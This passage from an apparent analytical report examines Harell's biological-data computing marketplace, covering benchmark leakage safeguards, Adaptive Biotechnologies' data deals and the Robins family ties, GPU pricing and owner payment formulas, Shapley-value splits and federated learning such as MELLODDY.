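Rounding scores also helps if the rounding is coarse enough. With rounding to the nearest five points, the majority vote still reaches about 75%, because roughly one random submission in ten scores far enough from 50% to reveal something about the hidden answers. Rounding to the nearest ten points prevents this almost completely, but would also hide most of the real differences between today's T cell models. A gentler rule is to report a new score only if it beats the builder's previous best by a clear margin.

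New test questions are the most reliable remedy but also the most expensive, because a laboratory has to measure the answers. A cheaper compromise is to split the hidden data, let model builders practise on one part, and use the other part once for the published result. Old questions can then be made public, as CASP's are after each contest, provided everyone stops treating them as a fair test. Harell hasn't announced any of these rules.

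### Who sets the test

Harell and its data owners earn money when builders pay for training runs, and they would also supply the test of whether the training worked, so they gain if the test makes the data look good. Even if nobody cheats, a test drawn from the same laboratory method as Adaptive's training data would favor models trained on those data, and the public test that Adaptive supplied may have favored ImmSET in this way. A strong result would then help sell the dataset without showing that the model works on anyone else's measurements.

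The data owners may also compete in their own tests. Adaptive has a model called ImmSET, A-Alpha Bio has one called AlphaBind, and staff at both companies can see the test questions. Harell has a further reason to be lenient about submissions, since a strict limit could discourage builders from paying for repeated runs.

There is still a case for letting them set the test, because only the company that made unpublished measurements can write questions about them, and public tests have the leakage problems described above. Insilico Medicine, which develops drugs with AI, makes this argument for its own service. Compare the Cloud's *Insilico Medicine opens its internal drug discovery benchmark to outside AI developers* reports that the company now offers outsiders a suite of more than 300 tasks because, it says, most public benchmarks are contaminated. Adaptive's record is also fairly encouraging.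 It supplied the answers for the 2025 T cell contest, released them afterwards, and published its own model's failure on one HLA type.

Biohub's *Accelerating AI in biology with community-driven benchmarks* describes a more open approach. Biohub worked with community groups and industry partners to choose six tasks in single-cell analysis, and it makes the whole benchmark freely available so that anyone can rerun it. This removes most of the suspicion about who controls the result, but it doesn't stop a builder from training on the test.

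Harell could get some of the benefits of openness without publishing the questions. Before the first submission, it could publish a hash of the test file, which would expose any later change. An independent group could hold the answers and do the scoring, and an outside laboratory could use a different method to repeat the measurements behind a sample of the questions. Harell could also run Graber's five-neighbour program inside the closed environment and publish its score beside the models' scores. If a model barely beats the program, its builder has spent a lot of money on little more than a way to look up old measurements. Publishing every result, including the bad ones, and marking the models that come from the company supplying the test would also help.

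### Buying predictions instead of training

A buyer on the marketplace wouldn't need a starting model or people who know how to train one. The buyer could also try a finished model on a few proteins with known answers before spending much money, which isn't possible with a training run.

The cost depends on the number of predictions. Harell hasn't published prices, but if a builder charged one cent per prediction, a company with 5,000 candidate antibodies would pay $50, against $2,400 for the hypothetical fine-tuning run. The costs would be equal at 240,000 predictions, ignoring staff and the cost of running the company's own model. A company that wanted to score all 2.6 million two-change variants of an antibody's heavy chain would pay $26,000. That company would probably do better to train its own model, and so would one with useful measurements of its own to add.

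Buyers' main difficulty is knowing whether a model will work on their particular protein, because a model with a good average score can still fail completely on some targets. Buyers can't safely compare products by the models' own confidence scores. Škrinjar and colleagues found that the score that best separated right from wrong predictions was 0.99 for one model and 0.75 for another, so a score of 0.9 would suggest a wrong prediction from the first and a right one from the second. It would be more useful for Harell to tell buyers how closely their protein resembles the training data, but precise answers could also help a rival work out what the data owner had measured.

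It is unknown who sets the prices, what commission Harell takes, whether a model needs a benchmark score before its builder can list it, or whether the builder can see what customers submit. A drug company would care a lot about that last point, because its queries could reveal what it is working on.

Harell also hasn't said whether data owners share in the fees for use. GeekWire's description of their share would exclude these fees, while Timmerman Report's broader description might include Harell's commission. If customers bought a million predictions at one cent each from a model that cost $2,400 to train, they would pay $10,000, and the data owner might get none of it.

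The marketplace would at least make such payments practical, because Harell could count each use and knows which data trained the model. But since builders can reportedly take their models and sell them elsewhere, a large deduction from their fees would give them a good reason to leave.

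## How Adaptive Biotechnologies has sold its immune data

Adaptive makes most of its money from clonoSEQ, a test that looks for the few cancer cells that may remain after treatment for blood cancer. Its other division, Immune Medicine, holds the data linking T cell receptors to antigens and sells access to them along with related laboratory work. According to Adaptive Biotechnologies' *Form 8-K* (2026), a July report to the US securities regulator, cancer monitoring brought in 92% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Immune Medicine had revenue of $5.4 million and a net loss of $10.1 million.

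Adaptive's deals before the Harell agreement are a useful record of what immune data can earn, although most of them also included laboratory services or rights to new medicines.

### Microsoft and Genentech

Adaptive and Microsoft announced a partnership in January 2018 to map which T cell receptors recognise which antigens. Adaptive supplied the laboratory measurements, and Microsoft supplied machine learning and cloud computing. The companies hoped to develop a single blood test that could detect many diseases from a patient's T cells. Microsoft also invested in Adaptive, but it was buying shares in the whole company, so the amount it invested is a poor guide to the price of the data.

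In 2020 the partners turned to COVID-19. Their work produced the free ImmuneCODE data and T-Detect COVID, a test for recent or past infection that US regulators authorised for emergency use in 2021. The universal test has not reached the market, and T-Detect is no longer among the products described in Adaptive Biotechnologies' August quarterly report, *Form 10-Q* (2026).

The agreement with Genentech, a drug company owned by Roche, brought in far more money. In December 2018, Adaptive agreed to find T cell receptors that recognise tumour antigens. Genentech got exclusive rights to use them in cell therapies, in which doctors give a patient T cells engineered to attack the tumour. Genentech paid $300 million upfront in early 2019. Adaptive said in filings at the time that it could later receive about $1.8 billion more, most of it dependent on the commercial success of the resulting medicines.

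No medicine from the deal reached the market, so Adaptive never received most of the $1.8 billion. The agreement was terminated on 13 August 2025, effective 9 February 2026. The August 2026 report gives no reason and doesn't identify which company ended it. Adaptive reported $7.5 million of Genentech revenue for the first half of 2025, but most of this was part of the upfront payment, which Adaptive had been recording as revenue over the years of work it covered.

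Genentech's $300 million paid for exclusivity across a whole field of cancer treatment and for years of research, as well as data. That research cost Adaptive a lot. Immune Medicine spent $24 million on research and development in the first half of 2026 alone, after the Genentech work had ended. At that rate, $300 million would cover about six years of spending.

### The two agreements with Pfizer

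Adaptive signed two agreements with Pfizer in December 2025, while the Genentech deal was ending. One licenses data and the other covers target discovery, the search for molecules that a new medicine could act on. The August report describes one agreement of each kind without naming the customer.

Under the data licence, the customer gets non-exclusive rights to a specified batch of T cell receptor data. Adaptive Biotechnologies records the revenue when it delivers the batch, and earns more if the customer renews the licence or takes further batches. This is the closest Adaptive has come to selling the data alone. Adaptive hasn't published the price, which would be a valuable benchmark for Harell.

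The target discovery agreement involves much more laboratory work. The customer sends samples, and Adaptive sequences the T cell receptors in them and identifies those specific to a disease. Adaptive has received an upfront payment of undisclosed size and earns more when it delivers the receptors. If the customer then develops medicines from them, Adaptive could receive up to $877.5 million more. It has counted none of that as revenue, because the events that would trigger those payments haven't happened.

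Adaptive has so far received much less than the possible $877.5 million. Immune Medicine's service and licensing revenue for the first half of 2026 was $9.2 million, about 1% of that amount and about $1 million less than a year earlier. The two Pfizer agreements contributed only part of this revenue, which also includes sequencing services for other customers. Adaptive may have booked some of Pfizer's money in December 2025, which these figures wouldn't show.

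A clear advantage of Pfizer's data licence over the Genentech deal is that Adaptive can offer the same data to other buyers, including on Harell. Genentech's exclusivity kept Adaptive from working with other partners on cancer cell therapy for about seven years.

### The plan to separate Immune Medicine

In June 2026, Adaptive announced that it planned to separate its two businesses (Taylor, 2026, *Adaptive plots splitting Pfizer-partnered drug discovery unit from diagnostics business*). Their finances had been diverging for some time. In November 2025, Adaptive reported that cancer monitoring was profitable and bringing in more cash than it used (Adaptive Biotechnologies, 2025). Immune Medicine lost $26 million in the first half of 2026.

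Adaptive argues that Immune Medicine may reach its long-term potential more easily outside a company built to sell diagnostic tests. By the end of 2026, it intends to choose a preferred way to separate the business. In the August report, Adaptive warns investors that suitable options may not emerge or may come on difficult terms, and that a separated business might struggle to raise the money it needs. Companies have to list such risks, so the warning doesn't mean that the plan is failing, but it is uncertain who will own the data on Harell in future.

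In July Adaptive also decided to wind down the T cell receptor sequencing service it sells to drug companies for research, over the second half of the year. Immune Medicine will focus on its receptor and antigen data, its AI models and target discovery for autoimmune disease. Adaptive must still sequence the customer's samples under the target discovery agreement.

The decision may slow the growth of Adaptive's data. The company has sometimes given research customers a discount in exchange for rights to their datasets, and with fewer sequencing customers it will have fewer chances to do this. It hasn't disclosed how much of its collection came from these deals, or whether the rights it obtained would let Harell's customers train on the data.

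Adaptive expected Immune Medicine's revenue to fall in the short term, but it rose. *Adaptive Biotechnologies Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (Edgeman, 2026) reports total third-quarter revenue of $83.9 million, including $72.6 million from cancer monitoring. That leaves $11.3 million for Immune Medicine, about twice the second-quarter amount. Final sequencing orders or a data delivery to Pfizer could explain the jump. Harell is an unlikely cause because its platform opened for early access only halfway through the quarter.

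### The agreement with Harell

Adaptive and Harell signed their "Data and Model Partnership and Platform Hosting Trial and Agreement" on 30 July 2026, 18 days before Harell's public debut. Adaptive summarises the terms and covers Robins's new role in two paragraphs near the end of the August report.

Adaptive licenses some of its T cell receptor binding data and some machine learning models to Harell, whose customers may train on and use them. The launch coverage mentioned only the data. Adaptive hasn't named the models, though ImmSET would be an obvious candidate. A customer might fine-tune an Adaptive model or pay for its predictions.

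In return, Adaptive receives set percentages of what customers pay for "training, inference, and gross model inference activities". At least one data owner therefore earns money from inference as well as training, whereas GeekWire in August linked the owners' share only to training runs. The summary doesn't explain how the two kinds of inference differ. One may refer to models that customers have trained on Adaptive's data and the other to Adaptive's own models, but that is a guess. The summary also doesn't cover models that customers take off the platform.

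Adaptive mentions no upfront payment in its summary, although Timmerman Report described data owners as "paid upfront". Adaptive may have left a small payment out of a short summary, or it may have agreed to different terms from other owners. If it gets nothing upfront, its income from the deal depends entirely on how much Harell's customers spend. Genentech, by contrast, paid Adaptive $300 million before anyone knew whether the receptors would lead to a medicine.

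Adaptive keeps ownership of everything it licenses to Harell and has promised not to provide the datasets to any other platform that charges by usage. This is valuable to a young company because competitors can't offer the same data on similar terms. Adaptive gives up little while few such platforms exist, and the promise as summarised doesn't prevent ordinary licences like the one to Pfizer. The restriction could matter more to a future owner of Immune Medicine that wanted to build its own usage-based service, if the agreement passes to that owner.

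The word "Trial" in the title suggests that Adaptive has not made a long commitment. The summary doesn't give the percentages, the length of the trial, the conditions for ending it or what would then happen to models that customers had already trained. Adaptive said it would attach the full agreement as an exhibit to its quarterly report for the period ending in September. Companies may black out commercially sensitive numbers in such exhibits, so the percentages may not appear there either.

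### Robins's overlapping interests

Robins was Adaptive's chief scientific officer when he founded Harell. Adaptive says that he decided on 24 July to become a consultant, and that there was no disagreement or problem with his performance. He signed the consulting agreement on 30 July, the same day that Adaptive signed with Harell, and it took effect on 1 August. Adaptive appears to have made the deal with Harell while Robins was still its chief scientific officer.

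The consulting agreement pays $12,000 a month for an initial 12 months, a total of $144,000 for that period, and can run for up to another year. Robins also keeps an interest in Adaptive's shares. If control of the company changes while he is still working for it, all his unvested time-based share awards vest at once. The summary doesn't make clear whether selling only Immune Medicine would trigger this.

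Adaptive's chief executive, Chad Robins, who signed the August report, is Harlan Robins's brother. The two founded Adaptive together, and their relationship is well known, but the summary of the Harell agreement doesn't mention it.

These ties matter because the two companies have opposite interests when they set Adaptive's percentage. The size of Robins's stake in Harell isn't public, but the founder of an 11-person startup usually owns a much larger part of it than an executive owns of a listed company with 160 million shares. Suppose Robins owned 30% of Harell and 1% of Adaptive. A change in terms that moved $100,000 a year from Adaptive to Harell would add $30,000 to his share of Harell's income and take only $1,000 from his share of Adaptive's, which would give him a strong reason to favour Harell.

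The deal may still be fair to Adaptive. Harell needed a respected dataset for its launch and may have offered generous percentages to get one. Outsiders can't judge this without knowing those percentages and what Harell pays a data owner with no connection to its founder.

Robins's consulting work creates a second overlap, because one of his tasks is to support the separation of Immune Medicine, the business that licenses its data to Harell. He could have to advise on a choice between a buyer that would keep the agreement in place, which would benefit Harell, and one that wanted to end it but offered Adaptive's shareholders a better price.

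Adaptive has disclosed that its board approved Robins's founding of Harell and that he served there as a director but not as a paid employee. August coverage of Harell's launch described him as its president, so his role may have changed after he left his job at Adaptive. Adaptive reported both agreements within days and promised to publish them. Nasdaq, where Adaptive's shares trade, requires the audit committee or another independent group of directors to review related-party deals for conflicts of interest.

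In its disclosure, Adaptive says the board approved the founding of Harell, but it doesn't explicitly say the board approved the terms of the data agreement. It also doesn't say whether independent directors negotiated those terms, whether Chad Robins stayed out of the decision, or whether anyone compared the terms with an outside offer. Adaptive doesn't mention owning any part of Harell. It holds 46% of another company, Digital Biotechnologies, in which some of Adaptive's related parties and their family trusts also own shares. Adaptive doesn't name those related parties in its August report.

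### Evidence of demand from other data owners

Adaptive's participation shows that a listed company was willing to place commercially valuable data on Harell in return for a percentage of sales. It did so even though a leak could reduce what Pfizer or a future buyer of Immune Medicine would pay for the same data.

But deciding whether to trust Harell was unusually easy for Adaptive. Its directors had known Robins for years, and he knew the data and their weaknesses from working there. A company without those ties would have to rely on a startup with no track record and few published security controls. It would probably ask for more money or more proof that its data were safe.

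Adaptive also had unusual reasons to try the platform. Its Immune Medicine division was losing money, had lost its largest partner and was about to give up its sequencing service. Any income from Harell would help, and evidence that AI developers will pay for the data could make the division easier to sell. A profitable company that uses its data to develop its own medicines would gain less from the platform and have more reason to protect its data.

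The Pfizer licence is better evidence that outsiders want Adaptive's data, but it doesn't show that they want access through Harell, because Adaptive delivers the data under that licence and Harell's customers never receive them. Large drug companies may continue to prefer a licence, which lets them inspect the data and combine them with their own. Harell's most likely customers for this dataset are therefore smaller model builders that can't afford such a deal, and their demand is still untested.

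If the separation of Immune Medicine brings in a new owner with no ties to the Robins family, that owner will have to decide whether to keep its data on Harell once the trial ends. Renewing on similar terms would be much stronger evidence than the original agreement.

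## Paying data owners from the price of computing

Whoever ends up owning Adaptive's data will judge Harell largely by how much it earns them. That depends on the owner's percentage of what builders pay for computing. Robins has kept the percentage private, so any estimate of the owner's income has to assume one.

### What "upfront" probably means

Timmerman Report describes data owners as "paid upfront", while GeekWire describes them as receiving a share of what builders pay during training runs. The accounts are consistent if "upfront" means early by drug industry standards. Both articles contrast the payment with drug royalties, which a data owner might wait many years to collect. On this reading, the owner gets nothing at signing and receives a share of the builder's payment for each run soon after it is made.

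Harell could instead pay the owner an advance at signing and later recover it from the owner's share, as book publishers do. That would move much of the risk from the owner to Harell. Ten advances of $500,000 would use up a third of the $15 million Harell has raised. Adaptive's summary of its agreement doesn't mention an advance, which makes the first reading more likely.

It is also unclear whether the percentage would apply to any separate charge for access to the data. GeekWire's term "compute revenue" would exclude such a charge, while Timmerman Report's broader wording could include it. Neither article explains how soon owners are paid or whether failed runs count toward their share.

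### How the price of one run divides

Suppose a run uses H GPU-hours at a price of p each. The owner's share is s, and each GPU-hour costs Harell c, mostly in rent to CoreWeave. Then

builder's payment = Hp

owner's income = sHp

what Harell keeps = H(p(1 − s) − c)

A hypothetical run on 64 GPUs for 100 hours uses 6,400 GPU-hours (H). At $3 per GPU-hour, the builder pays $19,200. If s is 20%, the owner gets $3,840. If c is $2.20, the computing costs $14,080, and Harell keeps the remaining $1,280 to cover its staff and everything else.

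An owner who had spent $5 million on a dataset would need about 1,300 such runs to recover that money. The runs would take almost 15 years if done one after another on the same 64 GPUs. Harell would keep less than $1.7 million from all of them, which an 11-person company could easily spend on salaries in a year. The smaller fine-tuning job described earlier, with eight GPUs for 100 hours, would earn the owner only $480, so recovering the $5 million would take more than 10,000 of those jobs.

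These figures assume that the owner receives 20% of the full price. If Harell deducted its computing costs first, the 20% would apply to $5,120 instead of $19,200, and the owner would get $1,024. The definition of revenue therefore matters as much as the percentage to a data owner negotiating with Harell.

At these prices, Harell would lose money on every run if the owner's share, s, rose above about 27%. Idle machines could also cause losses. Each GPU-hour Harell sells leaves $2.40 after the owner's share, and each one it rents costs $2.20. If its agreement with CoreWeave commits it to a fixed number of GPUs, it has to sell about 92% of their hours to break even.

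### Whether Harell can undercut the large clouds

Simplify's profile of Harell names three chips, the A100, H100 and H200. In November 2026 CoreWeave listed them at $2.70, $6.16 and $6.31 per GPU-hour on demand, meaning without a long commitment, and offered discounts of up to 60% to customers who commit. The invented cost of $2.20 is therefore plausible for an A100 at a modest discount, but an H100 would still cost $2.46 at the largest advertised discount.

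Robins has promised a lower price than Amazon, Microsoft or Google charges. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists an H100 in most US regions at $5.19 an hour before an update due in October, for customers who reserve and pay in advance. *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs that was last updated in October 2026, gives the newer price as $5.97. Google Cloud's *Dynamic Workload Scheduler pricing* works out at $4.79 an hour for an H100 under a "flex-start" plan, in which a job waits until machines are free.

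The last column of the table shows the discount Harell would need on CoreWeave's on-demand price to break even if it matched the cheaper large-cloud price and gave the data owner 20%. The AWS figures for the A100 and H200 predate the October update.

| Chip | CoreWeave, on demand | CoreWeave, 60% off | AWS, reserved | Google Cloud, flex-start | Discount needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | $2.70 | $1.08 | $2.21 | $2.40 | 34% |
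| H100 | $6.16 | $2.46 | $5.97 | $4.79 | 38% |
| H200 | $6.31 | $2.52 | $5.97 | no figure | 24% |

Without a discount, Harell would have to charge about $7.70 for an H100 to break even. That is more than any provider in IntuitionLabs' comparison charges, including the most expensive, Microsoft's Azure, at $6.98. The discounts Harell needs are all within the 60% that CoreWeave advertises, so the promise is feasible. But CoreWeave gives those discounts in return for commitments, so Harell would risk paying for idle machines.

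It was also a bad year to ask for a discount, because GPU prices were rising. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, from April 2026, reports a 40% rise in H100 rental prices as demand surged. If Harell fixed the price it pays in September for several years, it is protected from further rises but could overpay if prices fall. CoreWeave also rents out spare H100s at a "spot" price of about $2.46 and can take them back at short notice. That could suit small fine-tuning jobs that save their progress regularly, although a sold-out cloud company may have few to spare.

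The shortage helps Harell in one respect, because it gives the large clouds little reason to respond to a small rival's price cut. A builder may also care more about getting a GPU this week than about saving a dollar an hour. According to InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026), Amazon has sold most of its large committed capacity through 2027 and part of 2028, and some engineers struggle to get even ordinary machines on demand. This fits Robins's explanation of why the large clouds turned the idea down.

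Even if Harell undercuts the large clouds, cheaper computing is available elsewhere. IntuitionLabs found H100s for as little as $1.49 an hour on Vast.ai, a marketplace for other people's GPUs. Builders who want only computing can go there, so Harell's customers will mostly come for the data. But if Harell charges them less than Amazon or Google charges for computing alone, they pay nothing extra for the data, and the data owner's income has to come out of the gap between what CoreWeave charges Harell and what the large clouds charge their customers. For an H100, that gap is at most about $2.33 per GPU-hour (Google's $4.79 minus CoreWeave's $2.46), however good the data is, and Harell needs some of it too.

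### How better data can earn less

The main weakness of the scheme is that neither H nor p measures what the data are worth. AlphaFold, Robins's own example, shows how far the payment can fall below the data's value. Its training took roughly 76,000 GPU-hours. At $3 per GPU-hour and a 20% share, the scientists behind the Protein Data Bank would have earned $45,600 in total, or about 27 cents for each of the 170,000 structures. The archive's staff have estimated that replacing one structure would cost about $100,000. DeepMind must have used far more computing on experiments before the final run, and many others have trained on the same structures since. But even a thousand times as many GPU-hours would have brought in only about $270 per structure. At these rates, the scheme would have done very little about the injustice Robins complains of.

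The scheme can also reward owners for adding less useful data. *ImmSET* found that a T cell model learns more from new peptides than from extra receptors for the same peptides, but the owner would earn the same amount from either if the training runs were equally long. To earn more from each run, an owner would do better to add thousands of cheap, repetitive measurements, because they take longer to train on.

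Builders will try to use less computing. If a builder finds a method that needs half the GPU-hours, the owner's income from that run halves, even though the data contributed just as much to the model. Harell and the owner both earn more when code is slow or runs fail repeatedly. If an error in the owner's file ruins the $240 overnight run described earlier, and failed runs count toward the owner's share, the owner still gets $48.

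There are good reasons to accept some of this unfairness. Cloud companies already count GPU-hours, so the builder and the owner can agree on the bill. Paying by the data's value would require them to agree on that value, and they would have strong reasons to dispute it. The owner also gets cash within months, which matters to a company that is losing money on its data business.

An owner can also sell the same data many times. *The Economics of AI Training Data*, a market survey by Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025), lists "nonrivalry" among data's distinctive properties, meaning that one buyer's use leaves the data intact for the next. A hundred small customers might therefore pay more in total than one large one. Resold models would weaken this argument, because some of those customers would buy them instead.

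A premium price would be a more direct remedy. If the owner could add a flat fee F for each run, its income would become

sHp + F

With a $10,000 fee, the owner would earn $10,480 from the $2,400 fine-tuning job instead of $480, and would recover $5 million after about 480 jobs instead of more than 10,000. The fee should be flat, because even with a higher price per GPU-hour, the owner would earn less when the builder improved its code to use fewer hours. Harell could no longer advertise that job as cheaper than Amazon's cloud, but a drug company that needed the data would hardly object to a total of $12,400. A builder with no other way to get the data is probably willing to pay much more than the price of the electricity and chips. Public accounts of Harell don't mention such a fee or whether owners can set their own prices.

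### What licences, milestones and royalties pay for

Other data owners get paid in several ways, and no standard has emerged. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas documented AI training data deals from 2020 to 2025 across many fields and found five pricing methods, from a price per unit of data to commissions for new data. Goodwin counts three structures for AI research deals in the life sciences alone, and lawyers have to adapt older kinds of contract for each.

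The simplest method is a flat licence, in which the customer pays an agreed sum for defined rights. In April 2025 Tempus AI, which holds a large collection of cancer patients' records, agreed to build a cancer model with AstraZeneca and the drug developer Pathos. Tempus announced $200 million in fees for data licensing and model development. At 60 cents per GPU-hour, the owner's share in the invented example, Tempus would have needed 333 million GPU-hours to earn as much, or about 38,000 GPUs running nonstop for a year. The comparison is somewhat unfair because part of the money paid for Tempus's work on the model, but it still suggests that an owner whose data large companies badly want should try to license them before settling for a share of the computing bill.

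A licence can also cover a model trained on the data. Noetik, a startup, makes its own detailed measurements of tumour samples and trains cancer models on them. In January 2026 GSK agreed to pay it $50 million, plus annual fees, for non-exclusive use of the models. The $50 million consists of upfront payments and near-term milestones, which are payments due when the work reaches an agreed stage. Near-term milestones are fairly likely to be paid, but later ones often aren't, as Adaptive found with Genentech.

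At the other extreme, an owner can sell everything. In 2025 the genetic testing company 23andMe sold most of its business out of bankruptcy for $305 million to a non-profit led by its co-founder, Anne Wojcicki. It had about 15 million customers, so the price was about $20 per customer. The venture capital firm Compound describes an earlier sale at a much higher price in *selling data*, part of its business notes. Amgen paid $415 million for deCODE, an Icelandic company with genetic data on about 140,000 people, or nearly $3,000 per person. Both buyers got a whole business, so neither figure is the price of the data alone. Compound attributes deCODE's value partly to exclusive access and to unusually uniform, high-quality data. It also estimates that a patient's medical record is typically worth less than $130 alone but $1,300 to $6,500 when combined with genetic and other biological data.

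A training run on 15 million people's data would normally use far more GPU-hours than a run on 140,000 people's data. Harell's formula would then pay more for the larger collection, even though it was worth less per person. The formula also has no term for the extra value of combining records.

Data owners on Harell give up royalties, which would pay them a percentage of a drug's sales. A hypothetical example shows roughly what this costs them. Suppose a drug entering human trials has a one in ten chance of reaching the market, where it would sell $500 million a year for ten years, starting ten years from now. A 1% royalty would bring in $50 million if the drug succeeded. The royalty is worth only about $1.2 million today, after allowing for the risk of failure and discounting future money by 10% a year.

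That is still as much as the owner would earn from about 308 of the 64-GPU runs. The owner therefore gains by giving up royalties only if fewer than one run in 308 leads to a drug in trials. The chance must be much lower than that for a builder who is only trying out methods, and it is much higher for a company improving an antibody it already plans to test in patients, so a data owner might reasonably want different terms for each. But royalties would also put some builders off, since a startup that owes part of its future sales to several data owners may find it harder to attract a drug company as a partner.

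Compound's *The Sirens of Data Sales* warns biotech companies against selling data too readily to the leading AI laboratories. Compound expects a few large companies to emerge from this new market, but argues that most biotech companies lose value through such sales. It attributes their enthusiasm partly to the difficulty of selling anything to large drug companies. Harell's closed environment partly addresses the concern about lost value by keeping the raw data inside, but the data owner still helps someone else build a valuable model, and the payment from a single run is small.

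The Innovator's *Startup Of The Week* profiles Fairfield Bio, a marketplace for biological data whose founders want everyone who helped produce a dataset to benefit when someone sells it. This would reward more people than Harell's announced payments, which go only to the company that holds the data. Fairfield also puts special value on data unlike anything existing models have learned from, whereas a charge for GPU-hours doesn't depend on how novel the data is.

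### Paying for data nobody has shown you

Any seller of data also faces a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. A buyer can't tell what a piece of information is worth until they have seen it, but after that they no longer need to pay for it. Sellers of private data usually deal with Arrow's paradox through descriptions, small samples and confidentiality agreements, but buyers still can't learn from these how much the data would improve a particular model.

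A closed platform can do better because it can let a builder use data without seeing them. The builder could train a trial model on a random twentieth of a dataset, test it on the builder's own measurements and then decide whether to pay for the rest. With the same number of passes over the data, a trial of the $2,400 job would cost $120. If the trial model stayed on the platform, the owner would reveal very little beyond a score.

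A small trial can make the data look less useful than it is, however. By the *ImmSET* formula, a model that reaches an AUROC of 0.706 with 500 peptides would reach only about 0.56 with 25 of them, not far above guessing. A builder who saw that score might well reject a useful dataset. Keeping all 500 peptides but only a twentieth of the receptors for each would give about 0.63, if the formula holds for so few receptors. So Harell would have to choose the sample carefully, and the builder would have to trust that the owner hadn't picked the cleanest part.

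It might be better to run the whole job and show the builder only the final score. The builder would pay for the computing either way, but would pay the owner's flat fee only if it took the model away. The builder would need some measurements of its own for the test. The number of trials would also need a limit, since a competitor could otherwise use cheap runs to find out what a dataset covers.

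Even without formal trials, charging by the run makes Arrow's paradox less serious. A builder who guesses wrong about a dataset loses $2,400, whereas a drug company that makes the same mistake with a flat licence may lose millions. This is perhaps the best argument for Harell's pricing, especially with small companies that have never bought biological data. The early access programme may include trial runs, but Harell hasn't announced any.

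### Dividing the money between several owners

If Harell allows runs that combine data from different owners, someone has to divide the owners' share among them. Splitting it by the number of records is easy, but it would reward an owner for uploading a million measurements that did not improve the model.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides the money among owners according to how much each adds. Suppose a model trained on owner A's data alone is worth 60, one trained on owner B's alone is worth 40, and one trained on both is worth 120. The data are worth 20 more together than separately, and it isn't obvious who deserves the extra 20.

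Shapley's method averages what each owner adds over every order in which the owners could join. If A joins first, A adds 60 and B adds 60. If B joins first, B adds 40 and A adds 80. A's average is (60 + 80) ÷ 2 = 70, and B's is (60 + 40) ÷ 2 = 50. In the invented 64-GPU run, A would get $2,240 of the owners' $3,840 and B would get $1,600.

For n owners, owner i gets

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

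The sum covers every group S of the other owners, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of owners in S. The term v(S) is the value of a model trained on the group's data, so the last bracket is the value added by owner i's data. The fraction is the share of all possible joining orders in which exactly the owners in S come before i.

This is the only rule that always satisfies four conditions. It pays out the whole amount, pays the same amount to owners who contribute equally, and pays nothing to an owner who adds nothing to any group. If a model has two separate uses, an owner's payment for both also equals the sum of its payments for each.

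The cost rises steeply with the number of owners, because somebody has to train a model for every possible group of them. Two owners require three models and ten require 1,023, which at $2,400 each would cost about $2.5 million to divide a sum of a few hundred dollars. Researchers usually estimate the value from a random sample of the orders in which owners could be added, but even 20 orders of ten owners could take 181 runs, or about $434,000. Harell could realistically do this only with much smaller models, or by calculating the percentages once for each combination of datasets and reusing them for later runs.

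Owners could also try to cheat by uploading their data twice. Suppose A and B have similar data, so the two datasets together are worth only 80. A should then get 50 and B 30. But if A uploads the same data again under another company's name, A's two accounts get about 53 between them and B gets less than 27. Harell could easily catch an exact copy if it can read both files, but not if the owners hold the encryption keys and keep its staff out. A copy with small random changes would be harder to spot.

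The owners would also have to agree on the test that sets the values of 60, 40 and 120. Adaptive's data would probably look nearly worthless in a test of antibody binding, and A-Alpha Bio's would do badly in a test of T cell recognition. The fairest test is usually one based on the builder's own purpose, but then the percentages change with each customer and Harell can't reuse them. Even a perfect division wouldn't change the total the owners share, which still depends on the GPU-hours.

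## Other ways to share biological data, and what pooling has gained

How to divide money among several data owners matters only if a model trained on all their data is better than one trained on a single owner's. The Shapley example assumed this, with two datasets worth 20 more together than apart. Drug companies have tested it on real data, mostly through federated learning, in which each company keeps its data on its own computers and shares only changes to a common model. Pooling helped, but the clearest measurement is a gain of a few percent. It's unclear how much of the larger recent gains came from pooling and how much from using private data at all.

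### One round of federated learning

A coordinator runs the training in rounds. AWS describes essentially these steps in a guide for industrial customers:

1. The coordinator sends every owner the same model.
2. Each owner trains its copy on its own data for a set number of steps.
3. Each owner sends back its changed parameters and keeps the data.
4. The coordinator averages the parameters, and the average becomes the model for the next round.

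The usual average weights each owner by its number of training records:

new parameter = (n₁ ÷ N) × w₁ + (n₂ ÷ N) × w₂ + …

Here n₁ is the first owner's number of records, w₁ is the parameter's value after that owner's training, and N is the total number of records across all owners.

Suppose a parameter starts at 2.0. Owner A, with 6,000 records, moves it to 2.3. B, with 3,000, moves it to 2.6, and C, with 1,000, moves it to 1.0. The average weighted by record count is 0.6 × 2.3 + 0.3 × 2.6 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 2.26. If all three owners counted equally, the parameter would fall to 1.97 instead of rising. The owners therefore have to agree on the weights beforehand, and a small company with unusual data may want a different rule from a large one.

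If each owner takes one plain training step on all its data per round, the weighted average exactly matches one step on the pooled data. Taking more steps between rounds reduces network traffic but lets the owners' copies of the model diverge, so their average may not fit anyone's data well. In practice, this seems to do little harm. *Federation of toxicological data resources for in silico New Approach Methodologies (NAMs)* simulated three tasks in chemical safety, including predicting whether a molecule causes mutations, and found results comparable to training on pooled data. Apheris, a Berlin company that sells federated learning software, also found that the method can match ordinary training for two models of protein structure. Federated trials are therefore a reasonable guide to what Harell could gain by running one job on several owners' data in its own cloud, if it allows such jobs.

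The updates can leak data too, because each owner computes them from its private records. Secure aggregation hides the individual updates. Suppose owner A has an update of 0.3 and owner B has one of 0.6. They agree on a secret random number, say 17.2, which A adds and B subtracts. The coordinator receives 17.5 and −16.6, which look meaningless separately but add up to 0.9, the total of the two updates. Secure aggregation doesn't stop the finished model from leaking data.

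### What ten drug companies gained from MELLODDY

The first big trial was MELLODDY, which ran from 2019 to 2022. Ten drug companies trained shared models to predict how molecules behave in laboratory tests, such as whether they block a particular protein. They used more than 2.6 billion confidential measurements of over 21 million molecules, from more than 40,000 tests. According to World Pharma Today, the budget was €18.4 million, with €10 million from the drug companies, €120,000 from Nvidia and the rest from public grants.

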